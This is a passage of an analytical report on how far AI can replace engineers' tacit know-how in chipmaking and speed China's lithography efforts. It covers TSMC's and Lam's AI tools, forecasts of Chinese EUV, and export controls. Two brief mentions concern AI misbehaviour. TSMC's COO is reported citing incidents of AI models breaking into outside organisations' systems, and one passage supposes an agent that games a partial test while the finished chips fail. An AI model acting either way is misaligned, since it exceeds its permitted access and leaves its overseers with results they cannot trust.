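AI did well in these cases when some combination of three conditions held: someone had recorded what experts did, each attempt could be judged quickly and reliably, and the work consisted of text or code. The tutoring and customer-service systems had records of expert work, and the game agents got quick, reliable feedback. In the laboratory, the models had no data on most of what the novices did with their hands, and it could take days to find out that an attempt had failed.

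Chipmaking meets these conditions unevenly, as some rough judgements about five kinds of work show:

| Work | Records of experts doing it | Time to check an attempt | Text, code or data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a machine's control software | Plentiful, but private | Minutes in simulation, longer on the machine | Yes |
| Diagnosing faulty wafers | Plentiful, but private and often without the wrong guesses | Hours to weeks | Mostly |
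| Tuning a new process | Few, because the process is new | Days for a few steps, months for finished chips | Partly |
| Repairing a machine in a fab | Service reports, with little of what the engineer saw or felt | Often hours | No |
| Polishing EUV mirrors | Held by very few companies | Days or longer | No |

Slower feedback is the biggest difference from the games. A leading-edge wafer spends two to three months in the fab before anyone can test a finished chip. Suppose an AI agent needs 1,000 attempts to solve a problem. If a computer can check each attempt in a minute, the agent finishes in about 17 hours. If each attempt needs a finished chip and the fab can try 50 variants at once, the agent needs 20 rounds of three months, or five years. Those attempts also use up wafers that the fab could have sold.

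Engineers already avoid some of this delay by measuring wafers after individual steps and by running test wafers through only the steps they want to study. If each partial test took two days, the same 20 rounds would take 40 days. But a partial test can miss interactions between distant steps, which cause many of the faults that are hardest to explain. An AI agent that optimised for the partial test could get perfect results on it while the finished chips still failed.

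A better AI agent would also need fewer attempts. A system that mostly guesses and checks might need 1,000, while one that understood the physics might need 20. AI can therefore speed up the work even if the fab stays as slow as it is now, by an amount that depends on how well the agent reasons about unfamiliar problems. The experiments with tutors and call-centre agents tested how well a model reproduces what good workers already do, rather than this kind of reasoning.

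The conditions also favour different companies. TSMC and ASML own most of the records. A Chinese company without them has to rely on feedback, and it gets more feedback by running more wafers. Accurate simulation would help it most, because a simulated wafer costs almost nothing and produces results quickly. But engineers have to compare the simulation with measurements from real machines to make it accurate, and the companies with the most machines have the most measurements.

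## AI already at work in chipmaking

TSMC and the large toolmakers already use AI, but they publish little about how well it works, and most of that is advertising. The best public measurement comes from a game that the American toolmaker Lam Research ran with engineers and algorithms as players.

### Engineers against algorithms

Lam makes machines that etch wafers and deposit films on them. Each trial of a new etching recipe costs more than $1,000, so engineers typically test about a hundred combinations of settings out of possibly trillions. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) tested whether algorithms could find a good recipe more cheaply.

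Real wafers and machines vary too much for a fair contest, so the researchers simulated a single step, the etching of a deep, narrow hole. A player chose a recipe, or set of machine settings, and got back measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. The player who reached the target shape at the lowest cost won. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of producing that shape.

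The human players included three senior engineers with more than seven years of experience and three junior ones with less than a year. The seniors spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. All six improved quickly at first, then slowed as they tried to meet every requirement at once.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial is expensive. The most successful one predicted how far each untried recipe *x* would end up from the target, *μ*(*x*), and how uncertain that prediction was, *σ*(*x*). It then tried the recipe with the lowest value of

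*μ*(*x*) − *κ*·*σ*(*x*)

where *κ* is a positive number. It might therefore choose a recipe because it looked good or because the algorithm knew little about it. After each result it updated its predictions.

Kanarik and colleagues ran three such algorithms 100 times each, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. They let one unsuccessful run continue until it reached the target, which cost $739,000. The algorithms had no prior information about etching, so they wasted trials on settings an engineer would have ruled out. The rules also put the algorithms at a disadvantage. The algorithms did not use the pictures and submitted one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each, while the engineers submitted an average of four at a time, at $1,250 per recipe.

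Then the researchers had the best engineer start the work and an algorithm finish it. The engineer gave the algorithm the results of the early trials and a narrower range of settings to search. With the best algorithm and handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000. If the engineer handed over too early, most runs cost more than when the engineer worked alone. If the handover came too late, the engineer had already spent money on fine-tuning that the algorithm did better.

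The narrower range was valuable in itself. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that random guessing within it would have beaten the engineer's cost 13% of the time, compared with less than 0.2% without it. None of the algorithms working alone did better than 11%. The range is a short list of numbers, so some of the engineer's know-how was easy to write down.

The game covered one step and six engineers, and the summary of a 2024 talk about it, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, describes the simulation as "not precisely predictive". The savings would also be small by the industry's standards. If a new process had 300 such steps and each cost $105,000 to tune, the hybrid method would save about $16 million, while a fab can cost tens of billions. The method would matter more to a company short of senior engineers or machine time.

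Kanarik and colleagues expect algorithms to be especially useful when a process only needs retuning, for example after a move to another machine. A company with a stolen recipe faces much the same task, because the recipe is nearly right but the company's machines behave slightly differently. The company would once have needed experienced engineers to adjust the recipe, so even this fairly old kind of AI may make stolen recipes more useful.

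### What a newer model would bring to the game

Kanarik and colleagues wrote in 2023 that human expertise would remain essential "for the foreseeable future", because people were so much better at the early stage. That judgement concerned algorithms with no built-in knowledge of etching, and the researchers expected that algorithms with such knowledge could take over earlier. A language model of 2026 has been trained on much of the published research on etching and can also process the pictures. Running the same game with one would be an inexpensive way to find out how much earlier it could take over.

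Newer models might also be easier for engineers to trust. In 95% of their recipes, the engineers changed only one or two settings at a time so they could understand the result, whereas the algorithms changed many at once without explanation. A language model can explain its choices, although the explanation may not reflect how it made them.

Lam announced in 2023 that it was applying the study's lessons in its own development work, according to *AI for IC process technology development*. It did not say how much money or time this had saved.

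### What TSMC runs in its fabs

In June 2026 Nvidia announced that TSMC was using its processors and software throughout chip production. Design & Reuse's *NVIDIA and TSMC Bring AI Into Fabs to Advance Semiconductor Design* reproduces the announcement, which mixes AI with ordinary calculation on faster processors:

| Work | Purpose | Gain the companies report |
|---|---|---|
| Mask design | Calculate mask patterns that will print correctly | 20–50% better cost or speed than with conventional processors |
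| Materials research | Simulate chemistry | 50 times as fast on average |
| Process control | Keep wafers alike by analysing hundreds of thousands of process parameters | A "significant" reduction in variation |
| Scheduling | Plan the wafers' routes through the fab | "Notable" improvements in productivity |
| Inspection | Find and classify defects in images | Better detection, with no figure |

The companies give figures only for computing, not for yield. Faster computing may shorten a project much less than the figures suggest. If chemistry simulation takes up a tenth of a project's time, for example, making it 50 times as fast shortens the whole project by just under 10%.

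Most of these tools do not capture anyone's tacit knowledge. They rely mainly on physics to calculate mask patterns and on arithmetic to schedule work. Inspection tools come closest, because a neural network learns from pictures of defects that people have labelled and labels new ones as they would. According to Nvidia, TSMC now needs less relabelling and retraining when the process or the type of defect changes. If so, the tool should be more useful at the frontier, where both change often.

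TSMC is also building FabTwin, a virtual model of its fabs. A good enough model would let engineers test some changes without using up wafers.

### A rulebook for AI agents

TSMC has gone further in packaging its expertise for customers. Foundries have always given chip designers a process design kit, a rulebook for laying out chips that the foundry can manufacture. In a September 2026 interview with Aveek Sarkar, one of its directors, TSMC introduced an AI Design Kit to go with it. The opening of the interview appears in Design & Reuse's *Inside TSMC’s Evolving Design Ecosystem*. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit*, calls the new kit "agentic AI with foundry expertise".

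TSMC's AI design kit contains technical information about a manufacturing process, along with guidelines and methods, in a form that AI agents can use. TSMC demonstrated it in Munich in November. *TSMC Unveils an AI Design Kit That Lets AI Agents Design Chips* (Faisal, 2026) describes how it works. An engineer types a request in ordinary language, and an agent from a design-software company such as Cadence or Synopsys uses a language model and the kit to set up the software that places and connects the chip's billions of transistors. Engineers can spend weeks writing the scripts for this setup.

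*AI 반도체 판 바뀌나···TSMC, 1.4나노 고객사 확보 속도* (김, 2026) reports that the kit first supports A14, a 1.4 nm process that TSMC plans to put into mass production in 2028. A14 has 3.6 times as many design rules as TSMC's 5 nm processes. TSMC projects that the kit could make digital designers three to five times as productive and cut a typical 18-month project to 12 months or less, but it has published no measurements to support this. The kit doesn't cover a chip's architecture or logic, and TSMC has not shown agents taking a chip from specification to finished design without human help.

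Part of this work suits AI because software can automatically check a layout against the design rules, and rebuilding video games suits AI for the same reason. TSMC and Siemens have an agent that fixes violations of these rules, according to Evertiq's *Siemens, TSMC advance AI-powered chip design automation* (2026). Siemens (2026) also describes tools that look up design information for engineers, recommend next steps and carry out commands.

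The kit fits Cowan and colleagues' prediction that firms will write down more of what they know once it becomes worthwhile. But it covers how to design chips for A14, not how TSMC makes them. A rival who stole it might get some hints about the process but couldn't use it to manufacture anything. TSMC also intends to keep the kit exclusive to its own processes, and customers who rely on it may find it harder to move a design to Samsung. For now the kit probably strengthens TSMC's position.

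### Models trained on company files

Nvidia, which designs chips but doesn't make them, has published more detail than most companies about training a language model on internal documents. In 2023 its researchers built ChipNeMo by further training Llama 2, an open model, on more than 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of the company's design documents and code. In Nvidia's own tests, the largest version of ChipNeMo did better than GPT-4 at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts for design software.

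Much of GPT-4's disadvantage came from never having seen Nvidia's files. Today's models can search a company's files while they answer a question, so a company can now get much of the benefit of a specially trained model without training one. It still needs the files, which contain only what engineers wrote down.

Samsung's chip division let staff use ChatGPT in 2023, and engineers soon pasted confidential source code into it. Samsung then restricted such tools. Companies can now avoid this kind of leak by running models on their own computers. In 2025, ASML bought a stake in the French AI developer Mistral for €1.3 billion, partly to use Mistral's models in its own products and research.

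Chinese chipmakers publish very little about AI in their fabs. They may use less of it, or they may keep it secret, as Huawei does with its lithography work. Chinese researchers are more open about design. In 2025 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described QiMeng, an AI system that had designed a processor. The team reported that the processor performed about as well as a 2012 design from the British company Arm. Better design tools may help China get more out of its existing manufacturing processes, but they don't help its fabs make finer patterns.

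### "A three-year-old Superman"

Y.J. Mii, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, told a forum for students in Taipei on 15 September 2026 that advanced processes have no ready-made answers (Chen, 2026, *Advanced processes have no ready-made answers, says TSMC's COO*). He also said that TSMC did not see AI as an effective help in developing its next generations of chip technology, according to IT之家's *台积电COO米玉杰：AI像三岁超人，在尖端芯片设计上不太实用* (2026). One of the things holding back that research was a shortage of high-performance equipment, which AI could not solve.

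TSMC is especially cautious about using AI with sensitive research information, although Mii did not announce a ban. He warned that employees who used AI wrongly could leak or lose data, and mentioned incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations' systems. He compared AI to a three-year-old Superman, very powerful but unaware of the damage it could do.

Mii knows more about TSMC's research than any outside analyst, so his view deserves a lot of weight. His view also fits the theory that AI will do better at settled work with plentiful records than at new work. But if TSMC keeps AI away from its most sensitive research, it will learn little about how useful AI could be there. Three months earlier, TSMC had let Nvidia announce that faster simulations were helping TSMC design new materials, though Mii may have been thinking mainly of chatbots and agents.

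TSMC's trouble expanding abroad is a sign that it still depends heavily on experienced people. At the same forum, Mii described a shortage of management talent for its overseas plants (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*).

### Robots that service machines

Some know-how is manual skill, which software alone can't replace. Fabs automated wafer transport long ago, so most of the remaining manual work is installing, servicing and repairing machines. In December 2024 Lam introduced Dextro, a robot arm on a cart that a technician moves from machine to machine. Lam said that several advanced fabs were already using it and that it fitted replaceable parts more than twice as accurately as people did by hand. These claims come from the seller and concern routine tasks that someone has already described step by step.

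The more general-purpose robots of 2026 can pick up and pack parts on a production line. Repairing a lithography machine is much harder, because an engineer may have to reach into a cramped space, notice that a hose feels wrong and decide whether it matters.

Service robots may also do little to spread know-how. They resemble the turnkey devices that Collins described, which let the buyer benefit from a skill without learning it. If ASML serviced its machines with robots, a Chinese fab might need fewer visits from ASML's engineers, but it would still depend on ASML for the robots' software and spare parts.

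### One stolen copy or years of records

Putting expertise into software could weaken the chokepoint, because one stolen file could hold what hundreds of engineers have taught a diagnostic system. AI also makes ordinary documents more useful to a thief, because a language model can search a hundred thousand stolen fault reports in an afternoon. Reading them once required a team of experts.

AI could also strengthen the chokepoint, because the companies that control it own the best records. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (2026), which proposes a language-model system for diagnosing faults in fabs, estimates that a modern process generates 300 to 800 gigabytes of data for each batch of 25 wafers. At that rate, a fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month would produce 1.2 to 3.2 million gigabytes a month. TSMC can learn from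 the data from all its fabs, while a Chinese company has only its own data and any it can steal.

This advantage is largest in mass production. When engineers develop a new process, even the leading companies have few results to learn from, which Kanarik and colleagues call the "little data" problem. At this stage a newcomer is less far behind in data, but it has fewer people who know where to start looking. If a language model could supply that early judgement from published research and basic physics, the newcomer would gain more than the leader.

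A stolen model would also work best in a fab like the one it came from. A diagnostic system for TSMC's 2 nm process would be trained on data from EUV machines, which SMIC does not have. SMIC might gain more from TSMC's records of its first 7 nm process, which TSMC brought into production in 2018 with immersion machines. Those records may be incomplete, because fabs used to keep only samples and summaries of their data. A stolen model would also go out of date unless the thief could keep updating it, though this matters less for an old process that hardly changes.

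At the frontier, the incumbents' records therefore probably matter more than the risk of theft. At 7 nm and 5 nm, the risk of theft may matter more, because China already has the machines and the leaders solved many of the problems years ago. China's AI companies depend on those older processes, so leaked know-how could increase their supply of chips even if TSMC's lead at 2 nm kept growing.

A company that keeps its most valuable records away from AI for fear of theft protects them but learns less from them. A Chinese company that is trying to catch up has fewer secrets to lose, so it can give AI access to nearly everything it has.

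## Forecasts of how long the chokepoints will last

If AI helps Chinese engineers make up for missing know-how, Chinese lithography machines should reach commercial use sooner. Estimating how much sooner requires a baseline date that leaves AI out. The most detailed public estimate is a June 2026 forecast by Low, Turner and Dean for the AI Futures Project and The Substrate. They expect Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips to reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s, and EUV machines for 5 nm chips to do so in the late 2030s.

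### Adding ASML's years to a Chinese starting point

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which here is how long the same job took someone else. The AI Futures Project calculates it in two ways, both based on a single company, ASML.

The industry-level method counts from the start of each side's efforts. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, and TSMC began making 7 nm chips with immersion DUV 30 years later, in 2018. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE started in 2002, and adding 30 years gives 2032. Counting from each side's first sale of an early type of DUV machine gives a later date. ASML shipped its first in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm chips. SMEE shipped its first in 2011, and adding 27 years gives 2038.

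EUV took 23 years to develop, counting from 1997, when American companies formed a consortium to develop it, to 2020, when TSMC used ASML's machines to make 5 nm chips. China's effort began either in 2015, when a national industrial plan made EUV a goal, or around 2021, when Huawei took a central role. If China also takes 23 years, it will reach the same point in 2038 or around 2044.

In the product-level method, the forecasters matched China's best machine in 2025 with the ASML machine it most resembled. For immersion DUV, they matched the 28 nm prototype that SMIC was testing with ASML's machines of 2007. From 2007, it took eight years for ASML to ship a machine capable of 7 nm and 11 years for TSMC to begin 7 nm production. For EUV, they matched the Shenzhen prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5 nm chips.

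| Milestone | Method | Chinese starting point | Years added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | Industry-level | 2002 or 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032–2038 |
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | Product-level | 2025 | 8 or 11 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm | Industry-level | 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm | Product-level | 2025 | 12 or 14 | 2037–2039 |

Both methods in effect assume that China stays a fixed number of years behind. In the product-level version, it is 18 years behind ASML in immersion DUV and 17 to 19 years behind in EUV.

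The ranges understate the uncertainty because they reflect only the choice of dates, not the chance that ASML's history is a poor guide. The starting points are also debatable, partly because ASML grew out of an existing project at the electronics company Philips, while SMEE began more or less from scratch.

Matching machines is no easier, because a prototype can be advanced in one part and behind in another. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 W of EUV light. The sources in Western and Japanese prototypes passed that level around 2014, so a match based on light alone would put Chinese 5 nm production in the early 2030s. But China's mirrors are further behind, and a lithography machine is limited by its worst part, so it seems right to match the whole machine. The forecast date could suddenly become earlier if someone solved the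 mirror problem.

### Reasons to adjust the dates

The AI Futures Project treats these dates as a starting point and lists reasons to move them, without saying by how many years.

Several factors favour earlier dates. Chinese engineers know which approaches failed, so they can skip dead ends such as the liquid xenon that ASML tried in its light source before switching to tin. They can also learn from hired staff, stolen files and dismantled machines, and the Chinese state has hacked ASML several times. Chinese suppliers have stronger reasons to invest than ASML's suppliers had, because ASML's first EUV customers mostly made smartphone chips and bought tens of machines a year, whereas Chinese AI companies could create demand for more than 100. The latest round of the state chip fund, worth $48 billion, includes lithography among its targets. A completely different light source might also work,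 though the forecasters are very sceptical of that.

There are other reasons to expect later dates. Chinese fabs have avoided domestic lithography machines, so Chinese toolmakers get little practice. A Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". ASML could rely on suppliers that already led the world, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university research. A delay in one important component can hold up the whole machine. Export controls on etching, deposition and measuring equipment also make an EUV machine harder to test, because engineers can't test one properly without a 5 nm process around it.

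The seven experts whom Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed in 2021 ranked skilled people as the scarcest input for China's toolmakers. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* estimates that about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for toolmakers outside China. Few returned, but those who did brought valuable know-how and often got top jobs.

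The seven experts ranked people as the tightest constraint. If they were right, AI that supplied know-how would ease it. But an engineer brings a company recorded knowledge, unspoken habits and manual skill, and the survey results aren't enough to estimate how much of that a model could replace.

AI is another reason the dates could be earlier, but the size of its effect is very uncertain, and the AI Futures Project wants researchers to study it. None of the dates in the table accounts for this effect.

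### What other forecasters count as success

Other forecasts of Chinese EUV range from 2027 to well beyond 2036, partly because they are about different events.

By 2025, 27 people on the prediction site Metaculus had answered *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), and their median answer was November 2027. The question requires a "fully functional" machine, so a single prototype could count.

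The Forecasting Initiative at RAND, an American research organisation, set a stricter test in *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024). The machine had to process at least 90 wafers an hour, about half as many as ASML's latest model, and research machines and prototypes didn't count. In November 2024 the crowd gave a Chinese organisation a 45% chance of producing such a machine before 2030.

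Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports the newest estimate, from analysts at the bank UBS, who think China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade.

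ASML's history makes these forecasts easier to compare. ASML passed each of the same milestones at a roughly known date. If the product-level method were right, China would pass each one 17 to 19 years after ASML did.

| Forecast for EUV | What counts | When ASML got there | ASML's date plus 17–19 years | What the forecasters expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | A "fully functional" machine | 2010, if a full prototype counts | 2027–2029 | Median of November 2027 |
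| Patel | "Pre-commercial" machines | 2006–2019 | 2023–2038 | By 2030 |
| RAND's crowd | 90 wafers an hour, no prototypes | About 2017 | 2034–2036 | 45% chance before 2030 |
| UBS | EUV machines, presumably for mass production | 2019 | 2036–2038 | Unlikely before late 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale production of 5 nm chips | 2020 | 2037–2039 | 2037–2039 |

The Metaculus and AI Futures Project forecasts differ by about ten years, almost entirely because they use different definitions. Patel's forecast is also compatible with the others, because ASML's machines were "pre-commercial" for 13 years. China's Shenzhen prototype may already fit that description.

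RAND's crowd disagrees with the AI Futures Project, and their different definitions explain only about three years of the gap. The crowd still thought it almost as likely as not that China would succeed at least four years before the product-level method suggests. RAND did not score the answers, so participants had little to lose by being wrong.

In a companion question, *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), the same crowd gave a 37% chance that China would have immersion machines processing 140 wafers an hour before 2026. There is no public evidence that any Chinese machine reached that speed by the deadline. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared the crowd with a panel of experts. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), the experts were slightly more accurate and put more weight on how little time China had. Only one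 of the two deadlines has passed, so the comparison is a weak test of either group's accuracy.

ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. This could mean that China would reach ASML's 2020 position between 2030 and 2035, earlier than the AI Futures Project expects. It could also mean that China needed 10 to 15 years from 2024, until 2034 to 2039, which is almost the same as the project's dates.

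Some optimistic forecasts about China concern equipment other than EUV machines. American Affairs (2026) expects Chinese toolmakers to change the world's IT industry dramatically before 2030, which could happen without any EUV machines. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, but only 18% of their lithography equipment, mostly older machines and machines used in packaging.

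### The forecast meets the news

About a month after the June forecast appeared, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported on the Shanghai company, which Reuters then identified as Aishengna. ASML lost roughly $44 billion in market value. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated the news as an embarrassment for the forecasters.

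The headline misstates the forecast, whose earliest date is 2032. Five machines on trial at 28 nm are also far less than a fleet that makes 7 nm chips. The AI Futures Project had already accounted for the start-up Yuliangsheng, whose team Aishengna has since absorbed, aiming for mass production as early as 2027. The project expected a machine similar to one that ASML first shipped in 2009. If Aishengna delivered such a machine in 2026, China is 17 years behind instead of 18, and the product-level range moves from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035. If the ASML machine dates from 2008, as Tom's Hardware reports, the gap is still 18 years and the range doesn't move.

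The Chinese machines came later than the industry-level method implies. That method puts China 14 to 20 years behind, and ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, so China should have shipped its own between 2018 and 2024. UBS also likens China's present abilities to ASML's in about 2004. If China stayed 22 years behind, it would reach 7 nm production with its own machines in 2040. That date is probably too late, because Aishengna seems to have started with a better machine than ASML's first.

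UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031. This is compatible with the June forecast, because a company can make many immersion machines before any of them is good enough for 7 nm. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative* estimates that getting below 10 nm would require redesigned machines and several more years.

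In a journal article about priorities for the five-year plan that runs to 2030, leading Chinese academics and industry executives proposed trial runs of a 7 nm production line that uses only domestic equipment. The AI Futures Project infers that commercial-scale production would follow in the early 2030s, close to the early end of its own forecast range.

The July news weakened one reason for expecting delay. The project had advised readers to ignore announcements and watch whether fabs adopt the machines, and several large fabs are now due to test them. Tom's Hardware reports that since the end of 2025 China has required new fab capacity to get at least half its equipment from domestic suppliers, so Aishengna should have customers even if its machines are mediocre.

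Supply may be a tighter limit than demand. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries held 2026 output to about five machines. Even 20 machines from Aishengna in 2027 would be less than a quarter of the number that Chinese buyers got from ASML in 2024. ASML plans to expand its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027, from 130 machines a year to about 170. Nobody has published the Chinese machines' speed or accuracy. The forecast would look wrong if SMIC used these machines for the finest layers of 7 nm chips, in large volumes, before 2030.

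### Illustration: twelve years of work

Suppose that in 2026 China has 12 years of work left before it can make 5 nm chips at commercial scale with its own EUV machines. It would then finish in 2038, the midpoint of the product-level range. Suppose also that AI can make 40% of this work five times as fast and does nothing for the other 60%. These shares are invented. If *T* is the time the work would take without AI, *p* is the share that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, the time left is

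*T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) = 12 × (0.6 + 0.4/5) ≈ 8.2 years

China would finish in about 2034. Even if AI were so fast that the 40% took no time at all, the other 60% would still take 7.2 years, and China would finish in about 2033. Other shares give very different results:

| Share that AI speeds up | Years left if that share goes five times as fast | Years left if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
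| 20% | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| 40% | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 4.3 | 2.4 |

Once AI is five times as fast at its part of the work, further speed saves little. Raising AI's share of the work from 40% to 60% saves about two years, twice as much as making AI infinitely fast at 40%. To finish by 2030, China would need a fivefold speed-up on about 83% of the work. The forecast depends mainly on AI's real share, which nobody has measured.

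The case for a large share starts with the code, calculations and data analysis that fill much of an engineer's day. Better simulation would turn some physical experiments into calculations. Automated laboratories could run trials day and night, which should help most with materials such as photoresist, where one trial needs only a small sample. A national project could also run thousands of AI researchers at once to read every relevant paper and patent, examine each fault within minutes and compare many designs. Export controls limit China's supply of chips to run these AI researchers, but one high-priority project would probably need only a small part of it.

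AI researchers could also choose better experiments, so engineers would need to run fewer. This would shorten the physical work, the 60% that the illustration assumes AI leaves unchanged. In Lam Research's etching game, a fairly simple algorithm working with the best engineer roughly halved the cost of the trials. That was one simulated step, and a lithography machine is far more complicated. But if AI also halved the physical work in the illustration, about 4.6 years would remain.

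The case for a small share rests on work that takes a fixed amount of time, however skilled the engineers are. A wafer still takes two to three months to go through the fab. Testing whether a machine can run for six months without drifting out of tolerance takes about six months. Engineers can stress individual parts to make them fail sooner, but a part may fail differently under stress than in normal use. Suppliers also have to build factories, install polishing and measuring machines, and make trial batches. If AI helped every supplier except the mirror maker, the machine still couldn't be finished until the mirrors were ready.

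The formula also assumes that all the work happens in sequence. In a real project, engineers might finish the software three years early and then wait for the optics, so the time AI saved them would not start production any sooner. The AI Futures Project lists how much of China's work must happen in sequence as an open question.

AI can probably shorten a larger share of the remaining work for EUV than for immersion DUV. China already has immersion machines in fabs, and much of what remains is testing and tuning on real wafers, which AI can make more efficient but not instant. EUV still needs a lot of design and research, where AI can save more years, at least until the machines reach the fabs and the long trials begin.

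## Laws and company rules that restrict the movement of know-how

AI might help China speed up some work that foreign engineers could have taught it to do. Governments and companies have tried for decades to prevent this teaching. Some of their rules restrict people, others documents, and others the services that engineers perform for customers.

### Rules about people

Besides restricting chips, the US rules of October 2022 contain the most direct legal control on tacit knowledge. They require a "US person" to have a licence to support the production of advanced chips at a Chinese fab, even if no American equipment or information is involved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone physically in the United States. The control is direct because it keeps the engineer out of the fab, so officials don't need to work out what the engineer knows or whether anyone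 could write it down.

Within days, the rule led American toolmakers including KLA and Lam to start withdrawing staff from the memory maker YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 senior executives with US citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. One of them, Gerald Yin, the founder of the etching company AMEC, has since given up his US citizenship, so the rule no longer applies to him. In October 2023 the Commerce Department also exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in many allied countries. The rule never covered most of the people China wants to recruit. The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen would break it only if they were US citizens or permanent residents.

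US "deemed export" rules cover know-how that people share by showing or telling. If an engineer in California explains a controlled process to a Chinese colleague, the law treats the conversation as an export to China, and the employer needs a licence first. The rules exempt permanent residents, published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish. Licensing officers can check a list of documents but not what a new colleague learns by watching. Conversations also leave few records, so the effect of the rules is hard to measure.

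Such rules can complicate hiring for a global company. ASML advertised for a service engineer in Shanghai and required applicants to be legally authorised to use technology that the United States controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* questions whether any Mandarin-speaking engineer who isn't Chinese would apply.

In April 2025 the Dutch government published a draft law to screen researchers and master's students before they work with sensitive technology at the country's universities. The government expected about 8,000 checks a year. Because screening would restrict who begins to learn a skill, any benefit would appear years later, and the law would not affect engineers who have already left.

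### Photographs and memories

Taiwan treats its most advanced chip processes as a matter of national security. In August 2025, prosecutors charged three people over TSMC's 2 nm process. They said a former TSMC engineer who had joined Tokyo Electron asked engineers still at TSMC for confidential information, which they photographed for him. He allegedly wanted to improve an etching machine so that TSMC would choose it for 2 nm production. Prosecutors sought a 14-year sentence for him, and in December they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary.

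TSMC said it had found the leak through routine monitoring. Photographs and file downloads leave evidence, so courts can deal with them fairly well. The case suggests that recorded know-how is valuable even to a company that already works closely with TSMC. But the alleged beneficiary was a Japanese supplier, so the case is weak evidence of how well Taiwan's law keeps know-how out of China.

Courts have more trouble restricting the use of what people remember. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred Liang Mong Song from working for Samsung, but only until the end of that year. By then Samsung was mass-producing 14 nm chips. The order did not prevent Liang from joining SMIC in 2017.

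ASML relies on confidentiality agreements and limits each employee's access to sensitive information. According to Reuters' investigation of the Shenzhen project, such agreements are hard to enforce across borders, and European privacy law limits ASML's ability to track former staff. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment in California over stolen trade secrets against XTAL, a company founded by former ASML employees. The judgment may have deterred others, but it did not recover the know-how. XTAL went bankrupt, and Reuters reported that the engineer behind it continued to work in Beijing with state support.

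Access limits probably protect ASML better than lawsuits do, because employees can't take information they have never seen. With AI, companies could give up more by keeping these limits, because an AI assistant is most useful when it can search all of a company's files and connect what different teams know, which the limits are meant to prevent. TSMC is cautious about using AI in sensitive research for a similar reason.

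Some controlled knowledge is built into software. In December 2024 the United States restricted licences for software that could unlock immersion DUV machines for multi-patterning. Fedasiuk and Torres, writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), call such measures "meaningful speed bumps" and note that Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to develop their own tools for making 7 nm chips on ASML's machines.

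### Who repairs the machines

Servicing brings manual skill, diagnostic software and spare parts into a fab together. ChinaTalk reports that American toolmakers are not allowed to service China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still are. Servicing in China can provide up to a quarter of a company's income.

Some experts think the chipmaking machines in Chinese fabs would stop working within a year if their makers didn't service them. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire Chinese engineers to do this work. If the companies had to leave, those engineers would stay, and the fabs could hire them at higher salaries. A servicing ban would then cut off the companies' software, parts and foreign specialists, but not the local engineers' skills.

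The supply of parts may be the tighter constraint. Immersion machines use up their lasers, which come from ASML's American subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. It is unclear whether a ban would stop these suppliers from delivering directly to Chinese fabs. Beijing RSLaser might supply substitute lasers, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many parts.

No government has yet tested what happens when a large fleet of lithography machines loses its maker's support. The nearest precedent is the withdrawal of the American toolmakers in 2022. Chinese fabs kept operating, and SMIC has since brought a denser process into production. But SMIC could still get help from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and Chinese companies are much better at etching than at lithography.

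### Forty-five years of CoCom

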